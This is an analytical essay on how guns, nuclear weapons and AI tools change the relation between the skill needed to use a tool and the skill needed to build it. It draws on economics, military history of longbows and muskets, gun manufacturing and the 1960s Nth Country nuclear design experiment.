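# Guns, Nuclear Weapons and Autonomous Systems: How Tools Change the Link Between Skill and Effect

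## What does it mean to trade skill in use for skill in building?

Many tools let people do things that would otherwise take years of practice. Someone with a pocket calculator can find a square root without knowing a method, because the people who designed the calculator knew one and built it in. Weapons follow the same pattern. A gun lets a person with little training kill at a distance, and a nuclear weapon lets a few people acting on an order destroy a city. Much of the skill involved belongs to people who are far away when the weapon is used.

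*Skill in use* is what a person must know and be able to do to get the intended effect from a finished tool. *Skill in building* is what people must know and be able to do to design, make and maintain the tool. Technology trades one for the other when users need less skill because the makers used more. People have reached versions of this idea separately and for different reasons. Adam Smith noticed that firearms made a soldier's personal dexterity matter less, and George Orwell wrote in 1945 about the political consequences of a bomb that was very hard to make.

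Computer security provides a current example of this trade. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier distinguished skill, roughly what a person knows how to do, from ability, what that person can get done. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told US senators that they could bring down the internet in half an hour. There was some bravado in this, but whatever ability they had came from understanding the systems. The "script kiddies" whom other hackers derided understood very little and ran attack programs that others had written. As those programs spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier thinks AI is now speeding this up, since many AI systems can carry out an attack with minimal prompting, though skilled attackers still get more out of them.

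Schneier says the "gap" is widening, while the Berkman Klein Center's *Once, cyber-attacks required great skill. AI is changing that* (2026), a short notice of the same essay, describes AI as shrinking it. Both can be true of different gaps. The gap between what one person knows and what that person can do grows, while the gap between what novices and experts can do shrinks. Schneier's claim that skill and ability were the same thing for most of human history, until computers separated them, is more doubtful. He mentions neither guns nor nuclear weapons, and if Smith was right about firearms, the split is centuries older than the computer.

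### The argument in five premises

Between a person's intention and the effect lie separate tasks, such as finding a target, aiming and firing. Each of these is a *step*. The argument then goes as follows:

1. An effect needs several steps.
2. Each step needs skill.
3. A tool can carry out a step that a person used to carry out.
4. When it does, the skill behind that step comes from the people who built the tool.
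5. So the user's own skill is a poorer guide than before to what the user can bring about.

A tool that carries out one or more steps in this way is a *delegated tool*. There are two ways to measure what it changes. The *skill floor* is the lowest skill at which a user has a reasonable chance of getting the effect. *Uplift* is how much the tool raises a person's chance of success compared with the best alternative they already had. A tool can lower the skill floor a lot and still give some users little uplift. For example, a novice who could already have hired an expert gets little uplift from a tool that matches the expert.

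Some tools do not fit the argument because they take more skill both to build and to use than the tools they replaced. A power drill delivers more force than a hand drill, but its user also has more to learn, such as which speed to choose and what happens when the bit catches. The trade also has no fixed rate, since builders may need far more skill than they save any one user, or skill of a different kind. Part of the builders' skill is usually *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by practice and from each other and that written instructions do not fully convey, so someone can own the drawings of a device and still fail to make one.

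Which step the tool takes over also matters a good deal. *Expertise*, by the economists Autor and Thompson (2025), compares two American occupations in which computers replaced routine work. Accounting clerks lost the easy part of their job and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the hard part and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018 the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40. Autor and Thompson found across 303 occupations that removing expert tasks lets less expert people in, while removing inexpert tasks shrinks the pool of people who qualify. They allow that saturated demand could also explain why there are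 fewer accounting clerks. In MIT Sloan, Thompson gives the example of taxi driving, where satellite navigation replaced knowledge of the streets, the number of drivers rose sharply and wages fell.

Premise 3 alone does not imply a lower skill floor, because a tool that takes over only the easy steps does not change the floor.

### The gun and the nuclear weapon

To hit somebody at a distance with any weapon, a person has to find the target, decide to attack it, aim, and send something towards it with enough force. Archers supply the force with their own backs and arms, and have to hold their aim while they strain. In a gun, burning propellant produces gas that expands and drives a projectile out of a tube. Shooters only have to pull the trigger, because chemists have already made the powder and machinists have already bored the barrel. The shooter still has to find the target, decide to attack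 and aim, so the gun is a delegated tool for one demanding step out of several.

The builders of a nuclear weapon have to produce enriched uranium or plutonium and assemble it fast enough for a chain reaction to run before the device blows itself apart. The crew that launches it only has to confirm that an order is genuine and follow a procedure, which takes training, but not in physics. The blast is also so wide that small aiming errors, which could make a bullet miss, hardly matter against a city. Yet very few people are ever in a position to use such a weapon, so low skill requirements alone do not put a weapon's effect within everyone's reach.

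Both weapons leave a person to find and choose the target. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions of its own, using software or other tools. With autonomous weapons and AI agents, people can delegate the steps that a rifle leaves to its user, including noticing that something has gone wrong and trying another way.

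### Capability, control and accountability

*Capability* is what a system, or a person together with a system, can bring about. *Control* is the power to decide whether, when and against what the tool acts, and to stop it. *Accountability* is the obligation to answer for an effect, morally or legally.

The phrase "together with a system" resolves the old dispute over whether guns kill people or people do, because the capability belongs to the person and the gun together. The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought the question absurd. According to FutureLearn's summary of his argument, nobody would claim that the gun contributes nothing to a shooting or that it is wholly responsible.

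A lone archer holds capability, control and accountability together, but the five premises don't require one person to hold all three. A head of government may be able to order a nuclear strike without knowing how to launch a missile. The crew knows how to launch it but does not choose the target. The engineers who made the strike possible may have retired twenty years earlier and had no say in it. Measuring how skilled each of these people is would reveal almost nothing about who decides, and little about who should answer for the result.

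The *operator* is the person who uses or supervises the tool while it works. *Autonomy* is how far people have set a system up to act without a person's involvement, which is separate from how capable the system is. A landmine has more autonomy than a chatbot that waits for each instruction, because it goes off with nobody involved, but it can do only one thing, while the chatbot can help with thousands of things despite having almost no autonomy.

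Handing over a step is also different from handing over responsibility for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI agents should pass work to each other, argues that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, and so involves accountability for the outcome. This is ordinary management when both parties are people. A rifle can take over a step, but it cannot be held responsible for the result. It is much harder to say whether an AI agent could be held responsible than whether it can do the work.

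### A toy model with five steps

Suppose an effect takes five independent steps, all of which must succeed, and that a novice succeeds at each step with probability 0.3 and an expert with probability 0.9. Working by hand, the novice completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and the expert with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The expert is three times as likely as the novice to succeed at each step, but 243 times as likely to complete the task.

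If both use a tool that performs *k* of the five steps as well as the expert does, the novice's chance is 0.9ᵏ × 0.3⁵⁻ᵏ, and the expert's stays at 59%.

| Steps the tool does | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds | Expert's chance ÷ novice's | Novice's gain from the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 59% | 243 | – |
| 1 | 0.73% | 59% | 81 | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 2.2% | 59% | 27 | 1.5 points |
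| 3 | 6.6% | 59% | 9 | 4.4 points |
| 4 | 19.7% | 59% | 3 | 13.1 points |
| 5 | 59% | 59% | 1 | 39.4 points |

Delegating a step raises its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9, which triples the novice's overall chance and divides the ratio by three. The absolute gain grows with each step, because the first tripling adds half a percentage point to a 0.24% chance, while the last adds 39 points to a 19.7% chance and accounts for two thirds of the final total. The novice's success rate therefore changes very little over the first three rounds of automation and rises sharply over the last two.

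The skill floor behaves in a similar way, and it depends on what counts as a reasonable chance of success. If that is 50%, a user working by hand needs to succeed at each of the five steps with probability 0.87. With four steps delegated, the user still needs 0.76 at the remaining one, and with all five delegated the requirement disappears. A user who accepts a 10% chance needs 0.63 per step by hand but only 0.15 at the remaining step once the tool does the other four, so for that user the floor drops long before the tool is complete.

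Economists call production in which qualities multiply like this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, and that the tasks people still do become bottlenecks and rise in value. In the toy model, a novice working by hand gains half a percentage point by bringing in an expert for one step, while a novice who already has the tool for the other four steps gains 39 points. Partial automation can therefore make the remaining human skill more valuable than before, until a tool takes over that step too.

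The tool's reliability matters separately from the number of steps it performs. If its probability of success is 0.99 per step, a novice who delegates four steps has a 29% chance of overall success, and an expert who does the same has an 86% chance. Both do better, but the ratio between them is still three because it depends only on the steps they carry out themselves. If the tool's probability of success is only 0.6 per step, a novice who delegates everything has an 8% chance, more than thirty times the chance without the tool, while the expert works without it and keeps a 59% chance.

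### What the model leaves out

In practice, steps are seldom independent. Misreading the target spoils the aim, and a burglar who trips the alarm at the door makes every later room harder to rob. This dependence has been measured in AI agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave language models long tasks along with the plan and the knowledge they needed, and found that they made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier errors. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering helped.

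It is unclear whether the simple multiplication still holds on average. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) looked at results from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, on 170 tasks sorted by how long they take a human. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, and the tasks the agent completes 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was 0.25 (15 minutes against 59). Ord took this as rough support for the idea that a task consists of many steps in a row and that failure at any one of them can make the whole attempt fail.

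By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that curves of this kind cannot show this because they are averages. In the toy numbers, a group with equal numbers of novices and experts has an average success rate of 60% on one step and 30% on five. If everyone in the group were equally skilled, the five-step rate would be 0.6⁵, or 8%, so the higher figure could suggest that people get more reliable as they go. But nobody's reliability changed, and the rate is higher because experts make up nearly all of those who finish. Averaging an agent's results over tasks of different difficulty has the same effect. Zhao proposes running the same task many times. His own reanalysis, under assumptions he says the data cannot verify, does not support a falling risk. For now, the constant rate is only a decent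 first guess.

Retries help the novice. A novice who can tell that a step has failed, and can try it up to seven times, gets through it 92% of the time, slightly more often than the expert does in a single attempt. Repeating the whole task helps too. With four steps delegated, four independent attempts give the novice a 58% chance of at least one success, while a novice working by hand would need about 360 attempts for the same chance. But some failures prevent a second attempt because they use up the material or alert the victim. Attempts with the same tool also may not be independent, so multiplying the number of users by the chance of success may give a poor forecast. A commenter on Schneier's essay went further, arguing that a vast increase in script kiddies need not matter because defences that keep one of them out will keep all of them out. That is too sweeping, because targets and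 tools differ.

The toy model also leaves out materials, money and the willingness to act. Skill alone is not enough to make a nuclear weapon, and plenty of people who could poison a neighbour never do, a restraint that Schneier credits partly to long professional training. A fuller model would have to count these things, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) do for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimate the chance of success at each stage with and without AI, and also include the number of attackers, how often each one tries, and the damage from a successful attack. The toy model's per-step skill is only one of these four factors. Their model distinguishes three kinds of uplift, in how often attacks succeed, in how many attackers can launch them, and in how large or well defended a target attackers can take on.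 With the AI systems of 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine cases, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The structure of their model is more useful than its figures, which come from the judgment of experts and of language models standing in for experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Who pays for the skill, and what is left to judge

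Builders can justify putting enormous skill into a tool because they only have to design it once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a design costs $10 million, each copy costs $500 to make, and each user saves $10,500 worth of training. The tool pays for itself at 1,000 users, and at 100,000 users the design adds only $100 to the cost of each copy. Training, by contrast, has to start from the beginning with every new expert. So decades of research that save each user only a few months of practice can be worthwhile if enough people use the tool.

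A firm may also give AI a step that a person does better, because doing so can reduce the effort of checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps in a row, a person checks only the draft. Checking takes about the same effort however many steps led to the draft, so adding a neighbouring step to the chain requires no more checking, though it somewhat lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Returning that step to a person would break the chain and create another checkpoint. The paper finds that AI-executed steps do cluster together in documented business processes, as one would expect from this reasoning. The operator must then judge a finished product without having seen the steps that produced it.

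What remains valuable in a person who has such tools? Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, answer with a model of "cognitive tools" such as computers and AI. It divides human ability into three. Implementation skill (*s*) is how well effort turns into results. Opportunity judgment is how often a person spots something worth doing. Payoff judgment (*α*) is knowing what to do with a result once it is there, as when a doctor has a diagnosis and must choose a treatment. In the simplest version, each opportunity is worth

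α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s

to the user, where Δ is the value of a success and θ is the quality of the tool. The first term is what the person would achieve unaided, and it grows with skill. The second is what the tool adds, and it shrinks with skill, because work that the tool takes over would have cost an unskilled person more effort. Someone with half the skill gets twice the benefit. The whole sum is then multiplied by a factor for how many opportunities the person finds, so people who are good at seeing what to do gain more from the same tool. As tools improve, differences in carrying out a task matter less and differences in choosing the task matter more.

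Agrawal and colleagues cite some evidence for this from an experiment that randomly gave university debaters an AI tool. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility and refutation, which plausibly depend more on judgment. But the model is about value, which is not the same as capability. With the functions behind the formula above, a better tool doesn't change the user's chance of success, and the whole benefit is saved effort. The link with payoff judgment also depends on how people respond to a good tool. If they relax so much that they succeed less often, those with the best payoff judgment have the least reason to adopt it.

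Agrawal and colleagues treat full automation separately because it requires someone to fix the judgment in advance. A person with a tool can drop a plan that no longer makes sense, but an automated system in their model runs on judgment that its makers settled before the task began. That judgment is at best as good as what a person would have brought to the particular case. This leads to a paradox in which better tools make full automation less attractive, because they raise the value of the flexible human who uses them. The paradox depends heavily on this assumption about judgment, which fits a landmine very well but fits an AI agent that revises its plan halfway through a task much less well. If a machine's judgment could match or exceed the operator's in the case at hand, the argument for keeping the operator would have to rest on something other than the quality of the result.

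## Did guns need less skill to use and more to build?

Adam Smith gave the classic account of how firearms changed the skill soldiers needed in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Before firearms, he wrote, the better army was the one whose individual soldiers were stronger and more skilled with their weapons. Each soldier learned that skill separately, under a master or with chosen companions, as people in Smith's day learned fencing. Firearms brought the awkward soldier closer to the skilful one than ever before, he wrote, though not level with him, and soldiers could learn all the skill they needed by practising "in great bodies".

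Smith thought soldiers with guns still needed constant training, so his view is much weaker than the popular idea that anyone could pick up a gun and fight. Smoke, noise and the fear of an invisible death made order harder to keep than in an ancient battle, so he ranked regularity and prompt obedience above skill with weapons. Soldiers learned those habits through constant exercise under officers, so he thought a militia that drilled once a week or once a month would always be much inferior to a well-drilled standing army. Dexterity still mattered somewhat, since people attributed the superiority of Prussian troops largely to their expertness in drill.

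### The longbow and the people who could use it

The English longbow was cheap and easy to make, but an archer needed years to build the strength and form to shoot a heavy one well. In *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, the economists Allen and Leeson (2015) asked why only England relied on it. France and Scotland kept the crossbow, which Allen and Leeson consider the inferior weapon, even after longbowmen repeatedly defeated them.

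Allen and Leeson argue that a ruler who wanted longbowmen had to get large numbers of ordinary subjects to practise. Once those subjects could shoot, a noble who wanted the throne could recruit them and arm them cheaply. The crossbow was more expensive and harder to make, and it did not need a trained population. Rulers therefore had to choose between safety from foreign armies and safety from their own nobles, and Allen and Leeson think only England was stable enough to choose the longbow, the better weapon.

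If they are right, the skill a weapon requires affects who holds power. A king can lock up an armoury or watch a few workshops, but he can't take away people's skill at archery once they have learned it. English rulers, by contrast, worried about losing that skill. In the early sixteenth century, Parliament barred most people from owning crossbows, partly because it feared that practice with the easier weapon would leave the country short of longbowmen.

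England may have been stable only in comparison with France. When Schneier (2016) posted the abstract of Allen and Leeson's paper on his blog, in *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision*, one reader replied with a list of English upheavals that included the revolt against Edward II, the rising of 1381, Henry IV's coup and the Wars of the Roses. Another reader quoted Allen and Leeson's own description of France between 1100 and 1450, when its borders repeatedly expanded and shrank and independent states existed within them.

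The historian Hodgkins provides better evidence than either reader in *'Arrayed as if for War'* (2018). He studied English rebellions from 1381 to 1554 as military events and found that rebels regularly took their weapons, organisation and trained men from the shire militia, the system through which the Crown made able-bodied men keep arms and urged them to practise. When Wat Tyler fell at Smithfield in 1381, his followers began to bend their bows. In 1549 Cornish rebels reportedly took St Michael's Mount under heavy arrow fire, and rebels in Norfolk appointed their own commissioners to requisition supplies. The danger that Allen and Leeson describe was therefore real in England, but its rulers kept the longbow anyway. Rebels also got guns. The royal commander in the west reported capturing fifteen pieces of artillery from them in 1549, and Sir Thomas Wyatt's rebels had cannon and some handguns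 in 1554. Concentrating the manufacture of a weapon makes it easier to control, but rebels can still get it.

Allen and Leeson's puzzle also depends on how much better the longbow was than the crossbow. *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, an article on the effectiveness of premodern weapons, questions the view that the longbow alone decided England's victories. If archers won those battles only with the help of good ground, good commanders and dismounted knights, the French gave up less by keeping the crossbow, and their choice is less puzzling.

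### Were musketeers easier to train than archers?

*Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers*, a long post on the early modern weapons blog Bow vs. Musket, disputes a claim that circulates online, that an archer took decades to train and any peasant could learn the musket in a few hours. The post reviews the sixteenth-century English military writers who argued over the two weapons, and finds none on either side who named quick or cheap training as an advantage of firearms. It traces what it calls a myth to the historian Michael Roberts in the 1950s, but the general idea is older, since Smith published a more careful version in 1776.

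Two historians support the blog's case. David Eltis wrote that arquebusiers (who carried an early, lighter gun) and musketeers needed considerable training to be effective, and that even people who preferred the bow agreed. Bow vs. Musket also quotes Lindsay Boynton's 1967 book on the Elizabethan militia, in which he called the argument that firearms required less training "specious", because training was becoming more thorough just as guns replaced bows. Boynton's argument is weaker than his wording suggests, because armies were training men more in everything at the time, including the pike, so the trend does not show which weapon was harder to learn.

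The evidence about the gun itself is more persuasive. A musketeer with a matchlock, the usual type, had to manage the weapon, two kinds of powder, a ball, a ramrod and often a forked rest while holding a cord that burned at both ends. Sir John Smythe listed what could go wrong in *Certain Discourses* (1590): the ball rolls out if the muzzle dips, wind blows the priming powder away, damp spoils everything, and the gun overheats after seven or eight hurried shots. He wrote that a bow fails only when the bow or its string breaks.

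Smythe was campaigning to keep the bow, so he had reason to make his list long. But Robert Barret, who thought the bow obsolete, also warned that unskilled gunners might do themselves more harm than good, and suggested giving England's leftover bows to untrained men. At the siege of Leith, according to Bow vs. Musket, a badly trained man reached for his powder with a lit match in his hand, and the explosion killed and injured more men than the fighting did.

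Training gunners was also expensive. A 1567 plan to train 4,000 of them would have cost £16,656 a year, or about 125 days' wages per gunner at the ordinary person's rate of eight pence a day. Archery cost the Crown almost nothing, because people practised at their own expense and paid a fine if they didn't.

But these sources all describe a country where many people had been shooting bows since childhood. When Barret wrote that most men could handle a bow, compulsory practice had been in place for generations. Bishop Hugh Latimer, whom one of the blog's readers quotes, recalled getting bigger bows as he grew, and said that men never shoot well unless they are "brought up to it". Families had already provided that training, so its cost never appeared in the Crown's accounts. The figures show that a government with a ready supply of archers had to spend more to get a musketeer, but not how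 long a beginner would have taken to learn either weapon.

The blog's author concedes much of this in the comments, writing that muskets are far easier to aim and that "not cheaper to train" would have been a better title. Even after shooting many thousands of arrows, the author is more accurate with a musket. Nobody in the discussion could produce a period source that compared beginners with the two weapons. The closest was a boast by Humfrey Barwick, a soldier who favoured guns. According to one reader, Barwick said that after a few months with an arquebus he could shoot as well as the best archers in England, who had practised all their lives.

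Another reader guessed that a musketeer might need at least as much training as an archer to become more dangerous to the enemy than to his own side, but would stop improving much sooner. No data support the guess, but it fits the testimony from both camps. If it is right, the early musket shrank the difference between an ordinary shot and an excellent one, as Smith had claimed, but did not clearly lower the minimum skill needed.

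Why armies switched to guns is a separate question from how much skill guns needed. Sir Roger Williams, a veteran of the wars in the Netherlands whose *Briefe Discourse of Warre* appeared in 1590, said he would rather have 500 musketeers than 1,500 archers, partly because archers lose their strength on campaign. He preferred the gun because it did more damage, and ease of learning was not one of his reasons. His point about strength still supports the idea that the gun took over one of the archer's steps, since powder drives the ball equally hard whether the soldier is hungry or healthy.

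### Drill, supply and command

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "training" to mean several different things. A musket was easier to aim than a bow but harder to load safely. Soldiers also had to learn skills they could not practise alone, such as keeping their place while one group of musketeers advanced, fired and marched to the rear so that the next could take its turn. A man who lost his place could block his comrades' fire or open a gap for the enemy. Musketeers also needed people to give orders and keep them supplied with powder.

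In Geoffrey Parker's summary of Roberts's thesis, in *The "Military Revolution", 1560–1660 – a Myth?*, armies no longer needed exceptionally brave and skilled individuals once troops moved in unison, but they did need drill. Drill was so expensive that governments kept the men on permanently instead of sending them home after each campaign. Musketeers therefore trained in the state's regiments and on its payroll, whereas archers had learned in their own villages. If Roberts was right, the change in weapons moved military skill, and some political power with it, from the population to the government.

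An assassin with a pistol needs no drill. Even an early gun, if it fired, let someone kill one person at short range without most of the training an archer needed. Winning a battle with guns still took a great deal of skill, but more of it belonged to officers, drillmasters and quartermasters.

Guns also changed. The matchlock had taken over one hard step, supplying the force, and had added a long list of new ones for loading. The five-premise argument passes over this possibility, because it considers only the steps that a tool removes. Later guns removed many of the added steps too. The economic historian Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, notes that the flintlock, which made its own spark, spared the soldier some 32 steps with a lighted cord in his fingers. His estimates for French infantry show how much changed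 in 150 years:

| Approximate date | Successful shots per gun per minute | Guns per infantryman | Successful shots per infantryman per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1700 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1750 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The tenfold rise in the last column is a fourfold rise in the rate of fire multiplied by a two-and-a-half-fold rise in the share of men with guns. Hoffman credits the flintlock with only about 13% of the gain. Much of the rest came from the ramrod and the paper cartridge, which held a charge measured before battle. The remainder came from the bayonet, which turned every gun into a short pike, so armies no longer needed separate pikemen. The figures are for shots fired, not hits. Drill also improved over the same years, so the weapon doesn't account for all of the gain.

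### Where the gunmaker's skill went

Early guns were not especially hard to make. According to Hoffman, village blacksmiths had no trouble producing matchlocks, and only the flintlock called for more skill. To find out whether makers were getting better at their work, he compared the price of guns with the price of what went into them. His equation is

ln(*p*/*w*₀) = *a* − *bt* + *s*₁ ln(*w*₁/*w*₀) + … + *s*ₙ ln(*w*ₙ/*w*₀) + *u*

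where *p* is the price of the gun, *w*₀ is the wage of skilled labour, and the other *w*'s are the prices of inputs such as iron, wood and capital, each weighted by its share *s* of the cost. The constant is *a*, time is *t*, and *u* is the error. If guns get cheaper faster than their inputs do, *b* is positive, and it measures how much more the makers get out of the same inputs each year.

Hoffman estimated *b* at 0.8% a year for English pistols between 1556 and 1706, and at 0.6% for English muskets between 1620 and 1678. In most of the pre-industrial economy, it was no more than 0.1% over the long run. At 0.8% a year, the cost of a pistol relative to its inputs falls by about 70% in 150 years. Growth was faster in Frankfurt between 1399 and 1431, at 3% a year, because metalworkers were learning to cast handguns with less copper. This was probably risky, since early cannon often burst and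 maimed their gunners.

Hoffman had little data, with only seven prices for English muskets and twelve for pistols. He had to guess the cost shares, though other guesses gave nearly the same results. The growth he found in French muskets was too small to distinguish from zero. But his figures leave out makers' improvements to the gun, so they probably understate the progress.

They measure know-how building up in a trade, which is different from the skill that goes into each gun. The Frankfurt metalworkers knew more in 1431 than in 1399, and used that knowledge to make a gun with less material. Hoffman's account of seventeenth-century China separates the two more clearly. Ming and Qing emperors asked Jesuit missionaries to help them make better cannon. The Jesuits said they knew about cannon-making only from books, while the Chinese craftsmen who did the casting were arguably as good as any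 in Europe. The craftsmen had lacked information about design and testing, which Europeans had gathered through long experience of war. Written knowledge was enough here because the craftsmen already had the tacit knowledge.

In the United States, machines took over work that had required a gunsmith's skill. A traditional gunsmith filed each part to fit the parts around it, so a part from one musket might not fit another, and repairs needed a gunsmith too. After the War of 1812, the army's Ordnance Department found that armouries were spending more time repairing badly made weapons than making new ones, according to Financial History (2023). The War Department had already contracted Simeon North in 1813 to make 20,000 pistols with interchangeable parts. North used a milling machine, patterns and gauges, but seems to have made only a few hundred such pistols before the department changed the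 specifications. Decades later, the Vermont firm of Robbins and Lawrence succeeded on a fully practical scale when it filled a contract for 25,000 army rifles of the 1841 model, according to Invention & Technology.

A gauge moves skill from the worker who checks a part to the people who design and make the gauge. Someone has to decide how far a part can vary and still work, and someone has to make the gauge precisely. After that, a worker can check a part by seeing whether it fits. Thomas Blanchard's lathe made a similar change in woodworking. Craftsmen used to carve each gunstock by hand, but with the lathe, workers could copy irregular shapes a dozen at a time, according to ASME's *Springfield Armory Showcases the Machines that Shaped a Nation*. Our Plural History, a local history site, reports that by the early 1900s eastern European immigrants were arriving at the federal armoury in Springfield,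 Massachusetts, to fill semi-skilled and low-skilled jobs. The site does not give the immigrants' share of the workforce, but these jobs show that not every armoury worker had to be a gunsmith.

This took more than machines. The historian Merritt Roe Smith (1980) describes how craft traditions and local attitudes to work at the army's second armoury, at Harpers Ferry in Virginia, made people suspicious of machines and held back invention. *The Springfield Armory's role in developing interchangeable parts*, a case study, attributes Springfield's greater progress to its superintendent, Roswell Lee, along with government policy, demand for arms, and skilled gunmakers who could use what others had learned without being blocked by patents. Both armouries made the same kinds of weapon for the same government. Much of the skill in building therefore belonged to a community of people who taught each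 other, and the government could not create that skill by order.

### Printed guns and the maker at home

Digital design files further reduce the skill needed to make a gun. A designer works out the parts once and saves the design in a file, and a printer can then make many of them. The printer's owner makes far fewer decisions than a gunsmith did. In 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed published files for a plastic pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times before the US State Department had them taken offline within days. A file, like a trained AI model, costs almost nothing to copy, so removing the original does little to stop copies from spreading.

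Downloading a file does not give anyone the experience to recognise a badly printed gun, and a gun that fails can injure the person firing it. Someone who can buy a factory-made gun gains very little from printing one, while someone whom the law bars from buying may gain a lot. Printing matters most for control over who can get weapons. Rulers who preferred crossbows could count on few people being able to make them, and modern gun laws likewise rely heavily on manufacturers and dealers. Both kinds of control weaken when private individuals can make weapons with a machine at home.

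So an individual who wants to hit somebody does need less skill with a gun, although this took centuries of improvement to become plainly true and was doubtful for the first musketeers. Armies needed more drill and organisation than before. Building guns takes more skill across the industry as a whole, with its machine tools, gauges and accumulated know-how. The person making a particular gun also needed more skill in the case of the flintlock, but needed less with each machine that took over part of the gunsmith's work.

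## What does the nuclear weapon add to the argument?

Nuclear weapons have spread far less than guns. Village blacksmiths could make matchlocks and a hobbyist can now print a pistol, but more than eighty years after the first nuclear explosion, only nine states have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which does not confirm having them. People often explain this by saying the bomb is hard to build and easy to use, though "hard to build" and "easy to use" each cover several different things.

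A group that wants a bomb needs a design, enriched uranium or plutonium (the fissile material in which the chain reaction runs), and an organisation that can coordinate and pay physicists, engineers and machinists for years. Those people also need tacit knowledge that they cannot get from documents. Design knowledge and tacit knowledge are both skill in building, but fissile material is not a skill. In the toy model, raising the chance of a good design from 0.3 to 1 does almost nothing for a group with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the material, because its overall chance still cannot exceed one in a thousand.

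### Three young physicists and a design

In the early 1960s American officials had a practical reason to ask how far someone could get toward a nuclear weapon using only published knowledge. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts had begun to write about an unspecified "Nth country", and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

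In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from open sources. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government documents declassified, has published most of what is public about this Nth Country Experiment. The physicists could read anything unclassified and get unclassified help with computing. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that a raised eyebrow might reveal whether they were on the right track.

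The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three, with about three person-years of effort. The physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States had dropped in 1945, partly because they found the problem more appealing. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real Nth country's government might care more about quick results. Dobson and Selden concluded that their design was credible without a test, though they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

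Nobody built the device, so the "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical, and government censors have removed the passages on whether the design would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the surviving parts of the reviewers' critique are unfavourable. Livermore's calculations, made with programs the young physicists did not have, disagreed with theirs, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein therefore thinks people should stop citing the experiment as evidence that bombs are easy to design.

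Some evidence suggests that the design would have worked. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior weapons designer, had told them the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Frank also introduced their later briefings by calling the experiment a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. But Frank's comparison is very loose, and the official who wrote the notice was repeating what he had heard at a briefing. The design may well have been good, but the public record is not enough to establish that.

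Even a perfect design would have overcome only one of the four barriers. The experiment assumed a country with laboratories, explosives plants and fabrication shops. Its estimate for the plutonium plant was about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run, including pay for several hundred people. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the work, because these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs in their subject. Published knowledge may have lowered the minimum skill needed to design a weapon, but the experiment tested this only on very talented people.

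### Can people forget how to make a bomb?

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that people could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Physics textbooks would survive disarmament, but tacit knowledge exists only in the people who have it. If the last designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to repeat much of the original work.

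Part of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Several of the physicists thought the job would be easy once they had the fissile material, and the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining. An early plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a longer version of the argument. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

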